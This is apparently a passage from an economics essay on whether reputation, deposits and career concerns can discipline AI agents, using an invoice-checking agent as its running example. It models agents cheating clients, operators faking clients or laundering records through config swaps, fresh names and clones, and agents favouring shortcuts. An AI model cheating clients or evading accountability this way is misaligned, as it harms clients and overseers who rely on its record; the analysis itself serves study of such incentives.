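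The convention that still works when players make mistakes is "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them with probability q. Suppose each player leaves after a round with probability α = 0.1, and so stays for ten rounds on average. Cheating an established player gains 1 today. With probability 0.9 the cheater remains for the next round, where its expected payoff as a newcomer is lower than an established player's by q × (2 − α), or 1.9q. The dues deter cheating if 0.9 × 1.9q is at least 1, so q must be at least about 0.58.

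Players still cooperate under this convention, but their average payoffs fall short of full cooperation by α/(2 − α), or 5.3% here. Friedman and Resnick show that no equilibrium does significantly better when α is below 0.3. Established players must always do better than newcomers by enough to make changing names unattractive. The least wasteful way to create that difference is for established players to take something from newcomers, because they then gain part of what newcomers lose. Limiting newcomers to small sums until they have a record wastes more.

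The loss over a name's lifetime is about half of one round's cooperation, so it matters most for names that don't last. It is 0.5% of the total if a name lasts a hundred rounds on average and 14% if it lasts four.

Dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and *Magic* card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send a card first. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) describes a community with four levels of reputation. Starting newcomers at a higher level makes the community as a whole better off, but it also gives a member with a bad record more to gain by registering again.

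An entry fee can replace the dues. In the example with δ = 0.9, a fee of 45 for each new name is enough. Fees don't destroy value, because somebody receives the money, but they work poorly when a market's members differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick consider a case in which rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones. With α = 0.1, a fee would have to be about 111 to deter the rich, but a lifetime of cooperation is worth only about 10 to the poor.

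In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that an intermediary issues once per person in each market. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the identifier without seeing it. People may still use pseudonyms they can replace, but others will distrust them for it. Programs can be copied without limit, so for AI agents the identifier would have to be issued to an operator or something else that can't be duplicated at will.

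### Spare accounts and invented clients

Each player in Friedman and Resnick's model uses one name at a time, but an operator of AI agents can prepare several in parallel. In the example with six unpaid periods, the operator opens a second account while the first is still working honestly, and waits until the second has completed its six periods. The operator then cheats under the first name and switches to the second in the next period, which is again worth 140. An operator that opens one account in every period has seven accounts at different stages and can cheat in every period after the first six. If the wait is longer, the operator can do the same with more accounts.

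Waiting fails because it costs the operator nothing while another account is earning. Dues that use up real resources can still work. Suppose each unpaid period requires a job for a genuine client that costs the operator c. Six such jobs, the last done in the period when the operator cheats, cost about 7.9c when valued at that date. Cheating brings 40 more than honest work in that period, so a cost of a little over 5 per job removes the gain. Entry would then be worth only about 30 to an honest newcomer. The one-off fee of 45 also deters an operator with spare accounts, but it requires no waiting and leaves the honest newcomer with 55.

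Unpaid work is a weak form of dues for an agent that can do the job for a few cents. The dues cost even less if the operator poses as the client and rates its own agent.

To study such fake identities, Cheng and Friedman (2005) represented a market as a network that records which identities trust which others. A reputation function is any rule that turns this network into a score for each identity, and it is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links. They proved that every symmetric reputation function, apart from trivial ones, is vulnerable to fake identities. An attacker can copy the whole network with invented members. The attacker's copy of the most trusted member then has the same position in the pattern as the original, so it gets the same score.

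The proof does not cover functions that treat some identities differently from the start. A client might measure trust outwards from firms it already knows, so that a cluster of fake identities counts for little unless someone the client trusts has vouched for part of it. Cheng and Friedman found that some such functions resist fake identities, though asymmetry alone is not enough. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes letting an agent inherit standing from trusted agents that vouch for it. How well this resists fake agents depends largely on where the initial trust comes from.

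### When a larger reputation tempts

In the examples so far, an agent gains 50 by cheating, whatever its reputation. But a better reputation usually attracts larger jobs, which give the agent more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model this in *Tempting the Agent*.

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, sets up three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token and records the blockchain address that controls it. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients, and the validation registry holds proofs and attestations. The standard doesn't tie a token to a verified person or firm, and it leaves each marketplace to decide how to turn feedback into a score.

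Operators can usually transfer tokens of this type, so they might sell a good name. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by Tadelis in which such sales have opposite effects. In one, less skilled buyers acquire good names, which makes a record less informative. In the other, the prospect of selling a name gives its owners a reason to behave well for as long as they hold it.

Gatta and colleagues model an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level F measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much recent evidence supports them. After a period of honest work, F moves a fraction λ of the way towards the rating the work deserves, and M moves a fraction ρ of the way towards current activity. F and M together determine demand v, the value of the business clients entrust to the agent. Demand is zero if either F or M is zero, and each adds more to demand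 when the other is high.

In every period the agent chooses between two actions:

- Honest work earns a fee f on each unit of v. The agent pays for the quality it chooses, and it also pays a cost a per period on each unit of money it has tied up as a deposit. It keeps its name, with F and M updated.
- Cheating takes a share θ of v. The agent forfeits its deposit, which is a share κ of v, pays a fixed cost C to get back into business, and restarts with a low F and M.

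The agent picks whichever action has the higher total, counting the value of its position next period at δ times its worth. If a record changes so slowly that λ and ρ are practically zero, there is a simple test for how temptation depends on reputation. A larger reputation makes cheating more attractive if

(θ − κ) × (1 − δ) > f − aκ

and less attractive if the inequality points the other way. Without a deposit, the condition for temptation becomes θ > f/(1 − δ). The left side is what the agent can steal from each unit of business, and the right side is the value of earning the fee on that unit for ever.

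Gatta and colleagues set θ at 0.7, f at 0.06 and C at 0.05. With these values, a larger reputation strengthens the agent's incentive to stay honest if δ is above about 0.914 and weakens it if δ is lower. At δ = 0.9, an agent with demand of 0.2 can expect 0.12 from honest work forever and about 0.095 from cheating and restarting, so it stays honest. At the maximum demand of 1, it can expect 0.60 from honesty and about 0.655 from cheating, so it cheats. The agent switches to cheating at a demand of about 0.45, so a client who takes a large, well-established reputation as a guarantee would be wrong about this agent when the most money is at stake.

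These figures overstate the power of reputation, because in the limiting case a new name never recovers and its demand stays at 0.01. Gatta and colleagues also solve the full model, in which names do recover, on a grid with 300 values each of F, M and quality. The share of reputations at which cheating is profitable generally falls as the deposit grows. It is also smaller when δ is higher and when tying up money costs less.

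When λ and ρ are both 0.001, the full solution almost coincides with the formula. The two diverge as both rates increase to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and temptation may then rise with reputation over one range and fall over another. Gatta and colleagues chose these parameters for a hypothetical agent and have not yet fitted the model to market data.

An agent that cheats may do better to keep its old name if each new rating changes its average only slightly. With λ at 0.01, one theft that earns the worst possible rating lowers F only from 0.90 to 0.89, and the agent keeps its maturity. Gatta and colleagues find that a market which forces cheats to start from scratch generally has fewer reputation levels at which cheating is profitable. Having to take a new name therefore punishes a cheat when clients hardly react to the cheating, although it lets the cheat escape when they would punish the old name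 severely.

The model also assumes that clients always notice a theft. Yang and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely. Under the values they chose, a misled buyer is roughly 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with the highest reputation. If real buyers behave at all like this, a seller with a good name can steal more and is more likely to get away with it.

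### What a deposit can and cannot buy

Deposits directly reduce the proceeds of cheating, so they can work even when future business matters little to the agent. In the example with δ = 0.9, if tying up money costs 3% per period, a deposit of about 8% of the business entrusted to the agent makes honesty the better choice at every level of demand. An agent with δ = 0 needs a deposit of about 66%, because it has no future fees to lose and no reason to pay for re-entry. The money must also belong to someone whose loss would affect the agent's behavior, usually the operator.

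With a bond, someone must also decide when the agent has forfeited the money. An entry fee requires no authority to rule on misconduct, which Friedman and Resnick see as its advantage over a bond.

An honest agent pays a cost of a per period for each unit tied up in the deposit, which comes to a/(1 − δ) over time, while a cheat loses the unit once. If a is greater than 1 − δ, a larger deposit can therefore make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that, when records change very slowly, this effect does not widen the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable, as long as the fee more than covers the cost of the deposit. They leave open what happens with larger deposits, which might encourage cheating instead of deterring it.

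A deposit can also lower the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that as the deposit rises, the best level of quality for an agent that never steals stays the same or falls. In their model, good work benefits the agent only by attracting more business later, and the deposit makes that business less profitable. Quality also tends to fall as the agent's ratings improve, because the agent has less left to gain, and to rise as its record grows longer, because a good rating then attracts more business. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

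In this model the agent forfeits its deposit only for theft, not for poor work, so an agent with δ = 0 would choose the lowest possible quality however large the deposit. A deposit might stop an invoice agent from diverting a payment to its own account, but it would not get the agent to open the delivery note unless the client could prove that the agent hadn't opened it.

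## Career concerns when every copy has the same ability

If a bookkeeper's pay next year depends on how good people think she is at her job, she may open a delivery note even when nobody could prove she hadn't.

In the standard model of career concerns, nobody knows how able the worker is, including the worker. Everyone learns about her ability from her results, so she works harder to raise others' estimate of it. Unlike a relational contract, this incentive doesn't need a promise. It also differs from a reputation for honesty, where the agent knows its own type and clients try to work it out.

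### Fama's claim and Holmström's correction

Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what makes the managers of large corporations work for shareholders who hardly watch them. Shareholders usually own small parts of many companies, so few have much reason to oversee any one of them. Fama's answer was the labour market. Other employers judge a manager's talent by her record, so this year's results affect her future pay, even if she changes companies.

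Fama called this "ex post settling up". Setting a low salary in advance is no substitute for it. If employers cut a manager's salary beforehand because they expect her to shirk, she pays for the shirking on average, but stopping would not raise her salary.

In Fama's main example, a manager's productivity drifts over time, luck affects each year's measurement of it, and employers pay her their best estimate of it. If half of any surprise enters next year's pay, a quarter enters the year after, an eighth the year after that, and so on. These shares add up to one, so with an interest rate of zero and a long enough career, a manager who produces $1,000 less this year loses $1,000 in later pay. Fama conceded that a manager near retirement loses less. He also thought that some people lose more, such as young economists, because the quality of an article can matter more to them than to its publisher.

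Bengt Holmström formalised the argument in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1982, republished 1999). He found that full settling up is a special case, and that the labour market generally gives people too much incentive at some points in their careers and too little at others.

### What a unit of effort is worth

Suppose a bookkeeper works for two years, and her output in each year is y = η + a + ε.

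- η is her ability. Everyone starts with the same belief about it, a normal distribution with mean m and precision h_0. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a higher figure means less doubt.)
- a is her effort, which employers can't see. It costs her g(a), and each further unit costs more than the last.
- ε is luck, which has mean zero and precision h_ε.

Employers compete for her and pay her in advance what they expect her to produce. She makes no effort in the second year because no later pay depends on it, so her pay for that year equals her expected ability.

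At the end of the first year employers see y. They work out the effort a* that someone in her position would choose, subtract it, and treat the rest as a noisy measure of ability. Bayes' rule then gives

new estimate of ability = [h_0 × m + h_ε × (y − a*)] / (h_0 + h_ε).

An extra unit of effort raises y by one unit, and so raises next year's pay by h_ε/(h_0 + h_ε). She discounts that pay by δ, and chooses the effort at which

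marginal cost of effort = δ·h_ε/(h_0 + h_ε).

A unit of output is worth 1, so effort is efficient when its marginal cost is 1. If both precisions are 1 and δ is 0.9, the incentive is only 0.45. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, derive the same condition in terms of variances and point out that effort rises as luck affects the result less.

Employers expect her effort, so on average it doesn't raise their estimate of her ability. She keeps working because they would underrate her if she stopped. Suppose expected ability is 10 and effort a costs a²/2, so its marginal cost is a and she chooses 0.45. Employers expect an output of 10.45, subtract 0.45, and on average still estimate her ability at 10. If she made no effort, output would average 10, they would still subtract 0.45, and their average estimate would fall to 9.775. She would lose 0.225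 of next year's pay, worth about 0.20 today, to save about 0.10 in effort costs.

In a longer career, today's result affects pay in every later year, which makes the incentive stronger at first. The incentive then fades, because each result makes employers surer of the worker's ability and less responsive to the next result. With the same numbers, an endless career and fixed ability, the incentive starts at 1.56, above the efficient level. It falls to 0.53 once employers have seen nine results and 0.08 once they have seen 99. These figures use Holmström's formula as corrected in Heinsalu (2018), *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*. The printed version starts the sum a period too early, so it counts an effect on pay the worker has already received, and would give 2.56 at the start. Heinsalu finds that Holmström's qualitative conclusions still hold.

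If ability keeps changing, employers always have something new to learn, and the incentive settles at a constant level. Holmström's formula for that level is δ(1 − μ)/(1 − δμ), where δ is the discount factor and μ is the weight employers give to their old estimate when a new result comes in. With μ at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, the level is about 0.82. It reaches 1 only if δ is 1, which is Fama's case of a zero interest rate.

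Much of this argument depends on effort and ability adding together to produce output. *Career concerns with exponential learning* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) studies work in which only an able person can succeed, effort makes success come sooner, and a single success proves ability. Until success comes, effort rises and then falls, and under any wages that don't depend on output the agent works too little and too late. Catching a sophisticated invoice fraud may be closer to this than to Holmström's steady flow of output, because a model that can't recognise a forged change of bank details won't catch one, however many steps it takes.

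### Testing the premises on an AI agent

An agent has career concerns only if its ability is uncertain, whoever assigns later work sees its results, the agent itself receives the gain from looking able, and the same ability carries over to the later work.

A firm can resolve uncertainty about ability much more easily for an AI model than for a person. It can run the model overnight on a thousand old batches whose errors it already knows, but it couldn't put a job applicant through a thousand trial batches. If each batch is as informative as a month of real work, the precision of the firm's belief rises from 1 to 1,001 before the first real invoice arrives, and the incentive in the two-period model falls from 0.45 to 0.0009. The incentive stays that low because the AI model's weights are frozen, so its ability doesn't drift. Some doubt remains in practice, since next year's frauds may not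 resemble last year's, and operators change instructions and tools.

Testing still helps the firm choose an agent, but "effort" may not be the right word for what the test measures. If a model skips the delivery note equally often whatever is at stake, that habit is part of how reliable the model is, and the trial batches will reveal it. Career concerns can't change the habit, because they can only affect behavior that responds to the stakes.

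Ten thousand firms may run the same model on their invoices, and if they pooled their results, its ability would be very well known. But each firm usually sees only the results from its own batches, and some errors are discovered only a year later.

An AI agent also has no wage, so we multiply the incentive in the formula by v, the value the decision-maker places on being thought one unit more able. A bookkeeper in a competitive labour market has v = 1, because her pay rises one for one with her estimated ability. If the operator collects the fee and nothing that follows affects the model's choice of action, v is 0 and so is the incentive, no matter how uncertain the model's ability is or how public its results are.

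Ability carries over fully between instances as long as the weights and surrounding software stay the same, but only in part when the developer replaces one version with another. A replacement makes ability uncertain again, which should revive the incentive to build a reputation through good performance, but the new version may then receive the rewards for the old version's results.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a labour market in which AI agents are paid for their work. Eight language models and two fixed strategies competed over 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could either bid for jobs or train to improve a skill. Pay was a flat fee, so the quality of an agent's work affected only its public reputation and, through that, the jobs it got later.

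The models trained in 0% to 13% of rounds. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15%, although it trained in only 2.9% of rounds. Chiu and colleagues attribute its success to aggressive underbidding, with winning bids at about 55% of the posted budget. In a separate experiment they linked pay to the quality of the work, and agents then trained more over time and clients got more value. Evidently, the prospect of winning later work through reputation gave agents less reason to invest than direct payment for quality did. The simulation is only indirect evidence about careful work, because quality in the main experiments depended on skill and chance, so an agent couldn't skimp on a job it had already won.

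Their reputation rule gives old results less weight. In one set of runs, each new result cut the weight of all earlier ones by 15%, so the evidence about an agent could never exceed the equivalent of about seven results. This keeps new results influential, much as drifting ability does. But when a model's weights are frozen, its ability doesn't drift, so a client who discounts old results discards accurate information to preserve an incentive.

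### One ability, many copies

Holmström's analysis has one worker, whereas an AI model may run in many copies with the same ability, so good work by any copy raises the estimate of that ability for all of them. The extension to copies below is an original calculation, not a published result.

Let n copies share the same ability η. Each has its own effort and its own luck, and clients see all n results before they decide on later work. For now, suppose that each copy cares about its own later reward, which equals the new estimate of ability. That estimate is

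[h_0 × m + h_ε × (sum of the n results, each less a*)] / (h_0 + n·h_ε).

If one copy alone adds a unit of effort, the sum rises by one, so the copy faces an incentive of

δ·h_ε/(h_0 + n·h_ε).

If a single choice sets the effort of every copy, an extra unit from each raises the sum by n. The incentive per copy is then

δ·n·h_ε/(h_0 + n·h_ε).

With both precisions at 1 and δ at 0.9, the figures are:

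| Copies | One copy acting alone | One choice for all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.818 |
| 99 | 0.009 | 0.891 |
| 999 | 0.0009 | 0.899 |

With 99 copies, the incentive is one-fiftieth as strong as for a single agent if each copy treats the others' efforts as given, but almost twice as strong if each copy reasons that identical copies will all do what it does. Economics has no ready answer to which way the copies will reason, because that depends on how the model makes decisions.

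The weak incentive is a case of free-riding. A copy that works harder does all the extra work itself but shares the credit with 98 others. Someone who collected the rewards of all 99 copies would value a unit of effort by any one of them at 99 × 0.009 = 0.891 again.

The incentive also fades faster, because clients learn from all the copies at once. One round with 99 copies raises the precision of their belief from 1 to 100. In the next round, the incentive is 0.0045 for a copy acting alone and 0.45 for all the copies acting together, counting only the reward in the round that follows. In Bonatti and Hörner's setting, the incentive could vanish in a day, because the first copy to catch a sophisticated fraud would show that every copy can, and further catches would not improve their reputation.

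Copies of one model probably don't have independent luck, because they run on the same weights and may misread the same unusual invoice in the same way. If the correlation between their luck is 0.2, the 99 results contain about as much information as five independent ones. The collective incentive then falls from 0.891 to about 0.75, and the incentive for a copy acting alone falls to about 0.0075.

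Differences between copies help much more. Suppose half the uncertainty about an agent concerns the shared weights and half concerns things only that agent has, such as its memory store and tools. An observer then can't fully learn how good this agent is from other copies' results. One agent among 99, acting alone, faces an incentive of about 0.31, far closer to the single worker's 0.45 than to 0.009. An operator that wanted career concerns to motivate its agents would therefore have reason to let them diverge, though this would make them somewhat less predictable.

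Clients could also restore the full 0.45 by judging each account only on its own results, ignoring that the same model runs the others. Dewatripont and colleagues show that less information can sometimes increase effort. It can also raise overall welfare, which doesn't happen with explicit incentive contracts. One of their examples is a pass/fail exam taken by students who are likely to score close to the pass mark. But a client who ignores 98 relevant records is likely to choose worse agents, and a competitor who reads them has an advantage.

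### What could stand in for a wage

An operator can't usefully pay an instance, but it can keep a model in service, give it more computation or widen its permissions. Each of these rewards could replace the wage in the formula if it grows with the model's estimated ability and the prospect of it changes what the model does.

Continued deployment grows with estimated ability only up to a point, because the operator either keeps the model or replaces it. *Motivation Under Monopsony* (Stratton, 2026) analyses a similar situation for human workers who seldom get outside offers. An employer can always threaten to dismiss a worker after bad results, but she can demand a raise after good results only if another firm wants her. In the paper's introductory example, an extra unit of output raises a worker's expected later pay by ρ, the same ratio as before, h_ε/(h_0 + h_ε), if she is below the level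 at which the firm would keep her on her current wage. Above that level, it raises her expected later pay by only q × ρ, where q is the chance of an outside offer. With equal precisions and a q of 0.2, the increase is 0.5 for a worker below that level and 0.1 for a worker above it.

A model that one firm runs, and that has no outside option, has a q of zero. The threat of replacement may then secure acceptable work, but it gives the model no reason to do better. Stratton finds that workers whose jobs are safe make too little effort, while those close to dismissal work hard but avoid risk, which causes other problems. Operators also replace models because a cheaper or newer one has come out. The more often they do so regardless of results, the less a model's results can affect whether it stays.

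The computation an operator gives an agent can rise steadily with the agent's estimated ability, and the operator may have good reason to provide it without having promised to. If an able agent does more with an extra hour of computing than a weak one, a sensible operator gives the hour to the able agent. Employers likewise pay Holmström's worker more because it is in their interest, not because they promised to.

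Career concerns give the operator no reason to favor one identical copy over another. If one copy does well and another badly, the operator learns something about the model they share, but not which copy deserves the larger budget. It would raise or lower the budget for all of them, leaving each copy with the same diluted incentive of 0.009 as before. To reward only the copy that did well, the operator would have to promise to do so and then keep the promise against its own immediate interest. That would be a relational contract, subject to the usual conditions for one. The "tenure reserve" of computing credits that Su proposes is a promise of this kind.

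Wider permissions, offered as a reward, could appeal most to the agents most inclined to take shortcuts. An invoice agent that can release payments without approval finishes its work in fewer steps, so a policy that tends towards finishing quickly might respond to the prospect of that permission. The operator would also be giving the agent more power because of results the agent had a reason to improve, so overestimating the agent would do more harm.

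These rewards do not necessarily benefit a model just because a person would welcome them. More computation helps an agent complete later tasks, so it could motivate a policy that already favours completing them, but v is still 0 for a policy that takes only the current invoice into account.

### Whose career it is

A version of an AI model is a poor candidate for career concerns, because clients learn its ability quickly and its rewards stop when the developer withdraws it. A version can seem the natural counterpart of Fama's manager because it has a name, a fixed ability and a public record, and people usually compare AI models by version.

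The operator has income at stake, but if clients credit good work to the model, the operator shares the benefit with every competitor that uses the same model. An operator that runs three of the 99 copies gains 3 × 0.009, or 0.027, from a unit of extra effort by one of them. An operator can keep more of the credit if clients judge its whole service, including its instructions, tools and human checks, rather than only the model.

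The developer comes closest to having a career in Fama's sense. It earns money from all the copies and expects to sell further versions. Its skill at training models changes over time, and outsiders can only infer that skill from results. Its work on a version also affects all the copies together, so the relevant incentive is the 0.891 in the right-hand column of the table, provided its revenue follows estimated ability as a wage does.

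Only part of this incentive survives when a new version takes over. Suppose clients' beliefs about successive versions have a correlation of 0.5, so that a one-point rise in the estimate for the old version raises the estimate for the new one by half a point. If the replacement arrives before any rewards do, the developer's incentive drops from 0.891 to about 0.45. The old version's own incentive drops to zero unless its policy gives weight to its successor's prospects. The assumption of shared ignorance also fits a developer less well than a young manager, because a developer has usually tested a model thoroughly before selling it and so knows more about its ability than clients do.

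A developer's career concerns may still do little to improve how its model handles invoices, because the same model also writes code, answers medical questions and drafts letters. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole apply a career-concerns model to government agencies and conclude that having several missions weakens officials' incentives.

One possible reason comes from the formula for copies. It also applies to a single worker with n separately scored tasks, if all the tasks draw on the same ability and later pay depends only on the estimate of that ability. The more scores there are, the less each one moves the estimate. With the usual numbers, the incentive to put a unit of effort into a task is 0.45 with one task, 0.3 with two and 0.08 with ten.

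Vague missions weaken career concerns, according to Dewatripont and colleagues, because outsiders can't be sure what an agency was trying to do. An invoice agent told to be thorough, keep costs down and avoid bothering suppliers has a vague mission. If it queries few invoices, the finance manager can't tell whether it missed errors or was trying not to bother suppliers. She learns little about its ability, so the agent has little reason to impress her.

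Dewatripont and colleagues also find that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives, and that agencies with several missions get less autonomy. A firm that followed their reasoning would give its invoice agent one clearly stated job and score it on that job alone. It would be most reluctant to give wide permissions to a general assistant, because it could learn the least about how much care the assistant took from its results in any one task.

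## Which part of an AI agent could carry a reputation

Before a firm can score its invoice agent, it has to decide what the score belongs to. With a human bookkeeper, the same person does the work, signs the contract and suffers from a bad reference. With an AI agent, these roles are divided among an instance that checks the invoices, an account whose name clients recognise, and an operator that gets the money.

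*The Pando Problem*, an essay on individuality in AI systems, compares them to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Felling one tree leaves the others standing, so either a single tree or the whole grove can count as an individual, and which view is more useful depends on the purpose. For reputation, the individual has to last, its past has to predict its conduct, sanctions have to affect it, and replacing it has to take some effort or expense.

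### Six candidates

| Candidate | Does it last? | Does its past predict its conduct? | Do sanctions reach it? | Is it cheap to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Usually minutes or hours | Only within the run | Hardly, since it ends anyway | Yes |
| Account with memory store | As long as the operator keeps it | Yes, until the operator changes the model, instructions or tools | It can lose permissions, budget or a deposit | Yes, unless newcomers pay dues |
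| Weights of one version | As long as someone runs them | Well, for the same job and setup | Only if someone withdraws or retrains the model | Copies are free, but an equally good model isn't |
| Model family | Years | Loosely, from version to version | Through the developer's sales | No |
| Operator | Usually years | Fairly well, if it keeps its checks in place | Yes, through lost business and damages | A shell company is cheap, but an established business isn't |
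| Developer | Usually years | Weakly, for any one job | Yes, but one client hardly matters | No |

The account with its memory store looks most like an employee. But an operator can copy the memory store into a new account, which then has the old account's experience without the record of complaints against it.

Weights are the best guide to ability, but many products share them. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out in *Dissociative Identity* that most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Two invoice services with the same weights can differ in their instructions, tools and human checks, but a record kept for the weights alone would be the same for both.

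A model family keeps its name from one version to the next, and often a familiar manner. *The Pando Problem* suggests that, given enough data, a developer could probably recreate a model's character on different weights. A familiar manner therefore gives a client little evidence that the new version is as careful as the old one.

A family name is also a shared reputation. In *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, Neeman, Oery and Yu model a group of firms that share one reputation. Each customer meets one of the firms at random. They assume that customers have limited memories, because a firm would have no reason to keep investing in quality once customers were sure of its competence.

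The operator is better suited to carry a reputation than the other candidates, because it chooses the model, the instructions and the checks, and a dissatisfied client can stop paying it. But it can also change what it sells without telling clients, which is one reason some researchers doubt that reputation can work for AI agents at all.

### The argument that reputation cannot work

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a feedback loop. Others observe how someone behaves, form an opinion, and reward or punish accordingly, which affects later behavior. They list eight preconditions for this loop:

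1. Persistent identity: whoever receives a rating lasts, so old ratings still apply.
2. Behavioral continuity: past conduct predicts later conduct.
3. Iteration: the same parties deal with each other repeatedly.
4. Memory: both the rated party and the community retain what happened.
5. Observability: third parties see the conduct or get reliable reports of it.
6. Sensitivity to sanctions: the rated party experiences a worse reputation as costly.
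7. Costly identity: starting again under a new name is expensive.
8. Social learning: others see what happened to an offender and adjust.

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and can't be easily duplicated. They describe four features of language-model agents that undermine these conditions.

An agent's operator can replace its model, instructions or tools, and can replace, edit or delete its memory, while the agent keeps the same name. A new prompt can turn the same weights into a very different character. A persona can also drift without a new prompt. Hu and colleagues cite research in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations made a model drift from its trained persona roughly seven times faster. The operator can also copy the agent at almost no cost.

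An AI agent's parts can be swapped and the agent can be copied freely, so its identity is neither persistent nor hard to replace. Its past is a poor guide to its future because its parts and persona can change. Because its memory can be detached and it can be copied, punishing the agent doesn't change it, and other agents don't learn from the punishment. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, and that constraints and monitoring set up in advance should replace it.

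They also describe three ways to launder a record:

- In config-swap laundering, an operator changes the model, prompt or tools behind a trusted name.
- In clean-slate laundering, it drops a bad name and starts a fresh agent.
- In fork laundering, someone clones a trusted agent, modifies it and runs it under another identity, so that the clone benefits from its resemblance to the original.

A client can protect itself against clones by requiring proof of who operates the agent, since a clone can imitate the original's answers but can't forge its operator's digital signature. It is harder for the client to detect that a different agent has replaced the original under its genuine name.

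Some uses of reputation don't require all the listed preconditions. A client can use a record to choose between agents even if they are indifferent to bad ratings. The same two parties also don't have to meet repeatedly, as long as each new client sees what happened to earlier clients.

Hu and colleagues also discuss RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated language-model agents that works when identities persist, configurations stay stable and nobody tries to manipulate the system. They take this as confirmation that reputation works only under such conditions, which the open web lacks. But an operator can keep an agent's identity and configuration stable if there is a reason to. "Structurally" is therefore too strong, because the obstacle depends partly on how people deploy agents.

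### Feeling a sanction and responding to one

The sixth precondition matters most for discipline, and Hu and colleagues support it with evidence from humans. Social exclusion activates a brain region also involved in physical pain. Patients who have lost the bodily signals that accompany emotion can fail badly in social life even when their reasoning is intact.

This evidence concerns how humans come to care about their standing, and there may be other ways. A pricing program whose formula includes its seller rating will respond to a bad rating, though nobody supposes it feels anything. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions *E. coli* bacteria, which change course in response to changes in the nutrients and toxins around them. To deter an agent, the prospect of a sanction only has to make the careful action more likely.

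Hu and colleagues make a better argument with their "virtual jail" thought experiment. An operator writes into an agent's context that the agent has been punished for misconduct. The agent may produce remorseful text and promise to improve, but it loses the lesson when the context resets.

That is a serious problem for reform through experience. Deterrence doesn't depend on experience in the same way, because an operator can put the rule and its consequences into the context of every new instance. Deterrence then works only if the model gives that information some weight when it acts.

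### People behind companies and operators

Many companies have reputations, though they have no bodies either. Hu and colleagues reply that a company has people behind it: shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution, and employees lose their jobs.

An operator has people behind it in the same way. If a company sells invoice checking and its agent approves a fraudulent bill, clients leave and the shareholders lose money, whether a clerk or a language model made the mistake. On this reply, then, the bearer of a reputation can be different from whatever does the work. The reply leaves the argument against an instance's reputation largely intact, but it gives no reason to think an operator's reputation would fail.

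Hu and colleagues anticipate this and answer that responsible principals will gradually disappear, which they describe in three levels. At the first level, which includes today's paid model services, an identifiable operator can bear the consequences. At the second, chains of delegation grow so long that the person at the end takes the blame without much understanding or control. At the third, nobody is responsible for the agent, perhaps because another agent started it or its owner abandoned it. They cite blockchain agents that already control their own wallets, and they expect the web to move towards the second and third levels.

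Long chains of subcontractors are common in construction. The client holds the main contractor responsible for the result and leaves it to pursue the subcontractors. This gives the contractor a reason to choose them well and keep the chain manageable. An invoice service that passes work to four other agents can be responsible to its client in the same way. Some contractors will accept more risk than they understand, but clients can still identify who is responsible.

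This solution fails at the third level. Clients can refuse to hire an agent with no operator, but bystanders it harms never had that choice. The forecast of how many agents will end up at this level rests on a few blockchain cases, which are weak evidence.

The paper takes its title from dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states, with memory gaps between them. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving such a person a credit score. Legal scholars describe three approaches to liability in these cases: hold each personality responsible, treat the personalities as symptoms, or hold the body accountable as a unit. Courts have never settled on one. But a lender can freeze an account without knowing which personality ran up the debt, and a client can stop paying an operator without knowing which instance made the error.

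### Tying a record to an exact configuration

An operator's reputation deters config-swap laundering only if clients notice soon enough. Suppose an operator earns 12 a month from a client and could earn 8 more by switching to a cheaper, careless model, but the client will leave for good once it notices. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the switch pays only if the client takes 18 months or longer to notice. Reputation therefore protects clients better against errors that show up in the next batch than against fraud that takes years to surface.

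Configuration binding would remove the delay. It cryptographically links an agent's identity to the exact model, prompt, tools and memory it runs with. Any change triggers a new evaluation and restarts the record. Hu and colleagues regard zero-knowledge proofs as the most serious current attempt at this. These proofs let an operator show that it ran the declared configuration without revealing the details.

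Each restart discards evidence. In the earlier example, a client who starts at even odds puts the odds that an agent is careful at about 58 to 1 after five clean batches. A full restart returns the odds to even, and the agent needs five more clean batches to recover. If the operator updates something every month and the client sends one batch a month, the record never contains more than one result.

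Most updates probably change little, so a partial discount makes more sense. Suppose the client thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has in effect produced a new agent, and a 90% chance that nothing relevant has changed. The odds then fall only to about 14 to 1, and two clean batches more than restore them. The operator could reduce the doubt further by running the new configuration on old batches whose errors the client already knows.

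A long-lived agent causes a worse problem, because its memory store is part of its configuration. If it writes a note after every invoice and each note counts as a change, its record restarts each time. Leaving memory out of the binding avoids this, but memory can change an agent's behavior as much as a new prompt does. Hu and colleagues list how finely to define a configuration as an open question.

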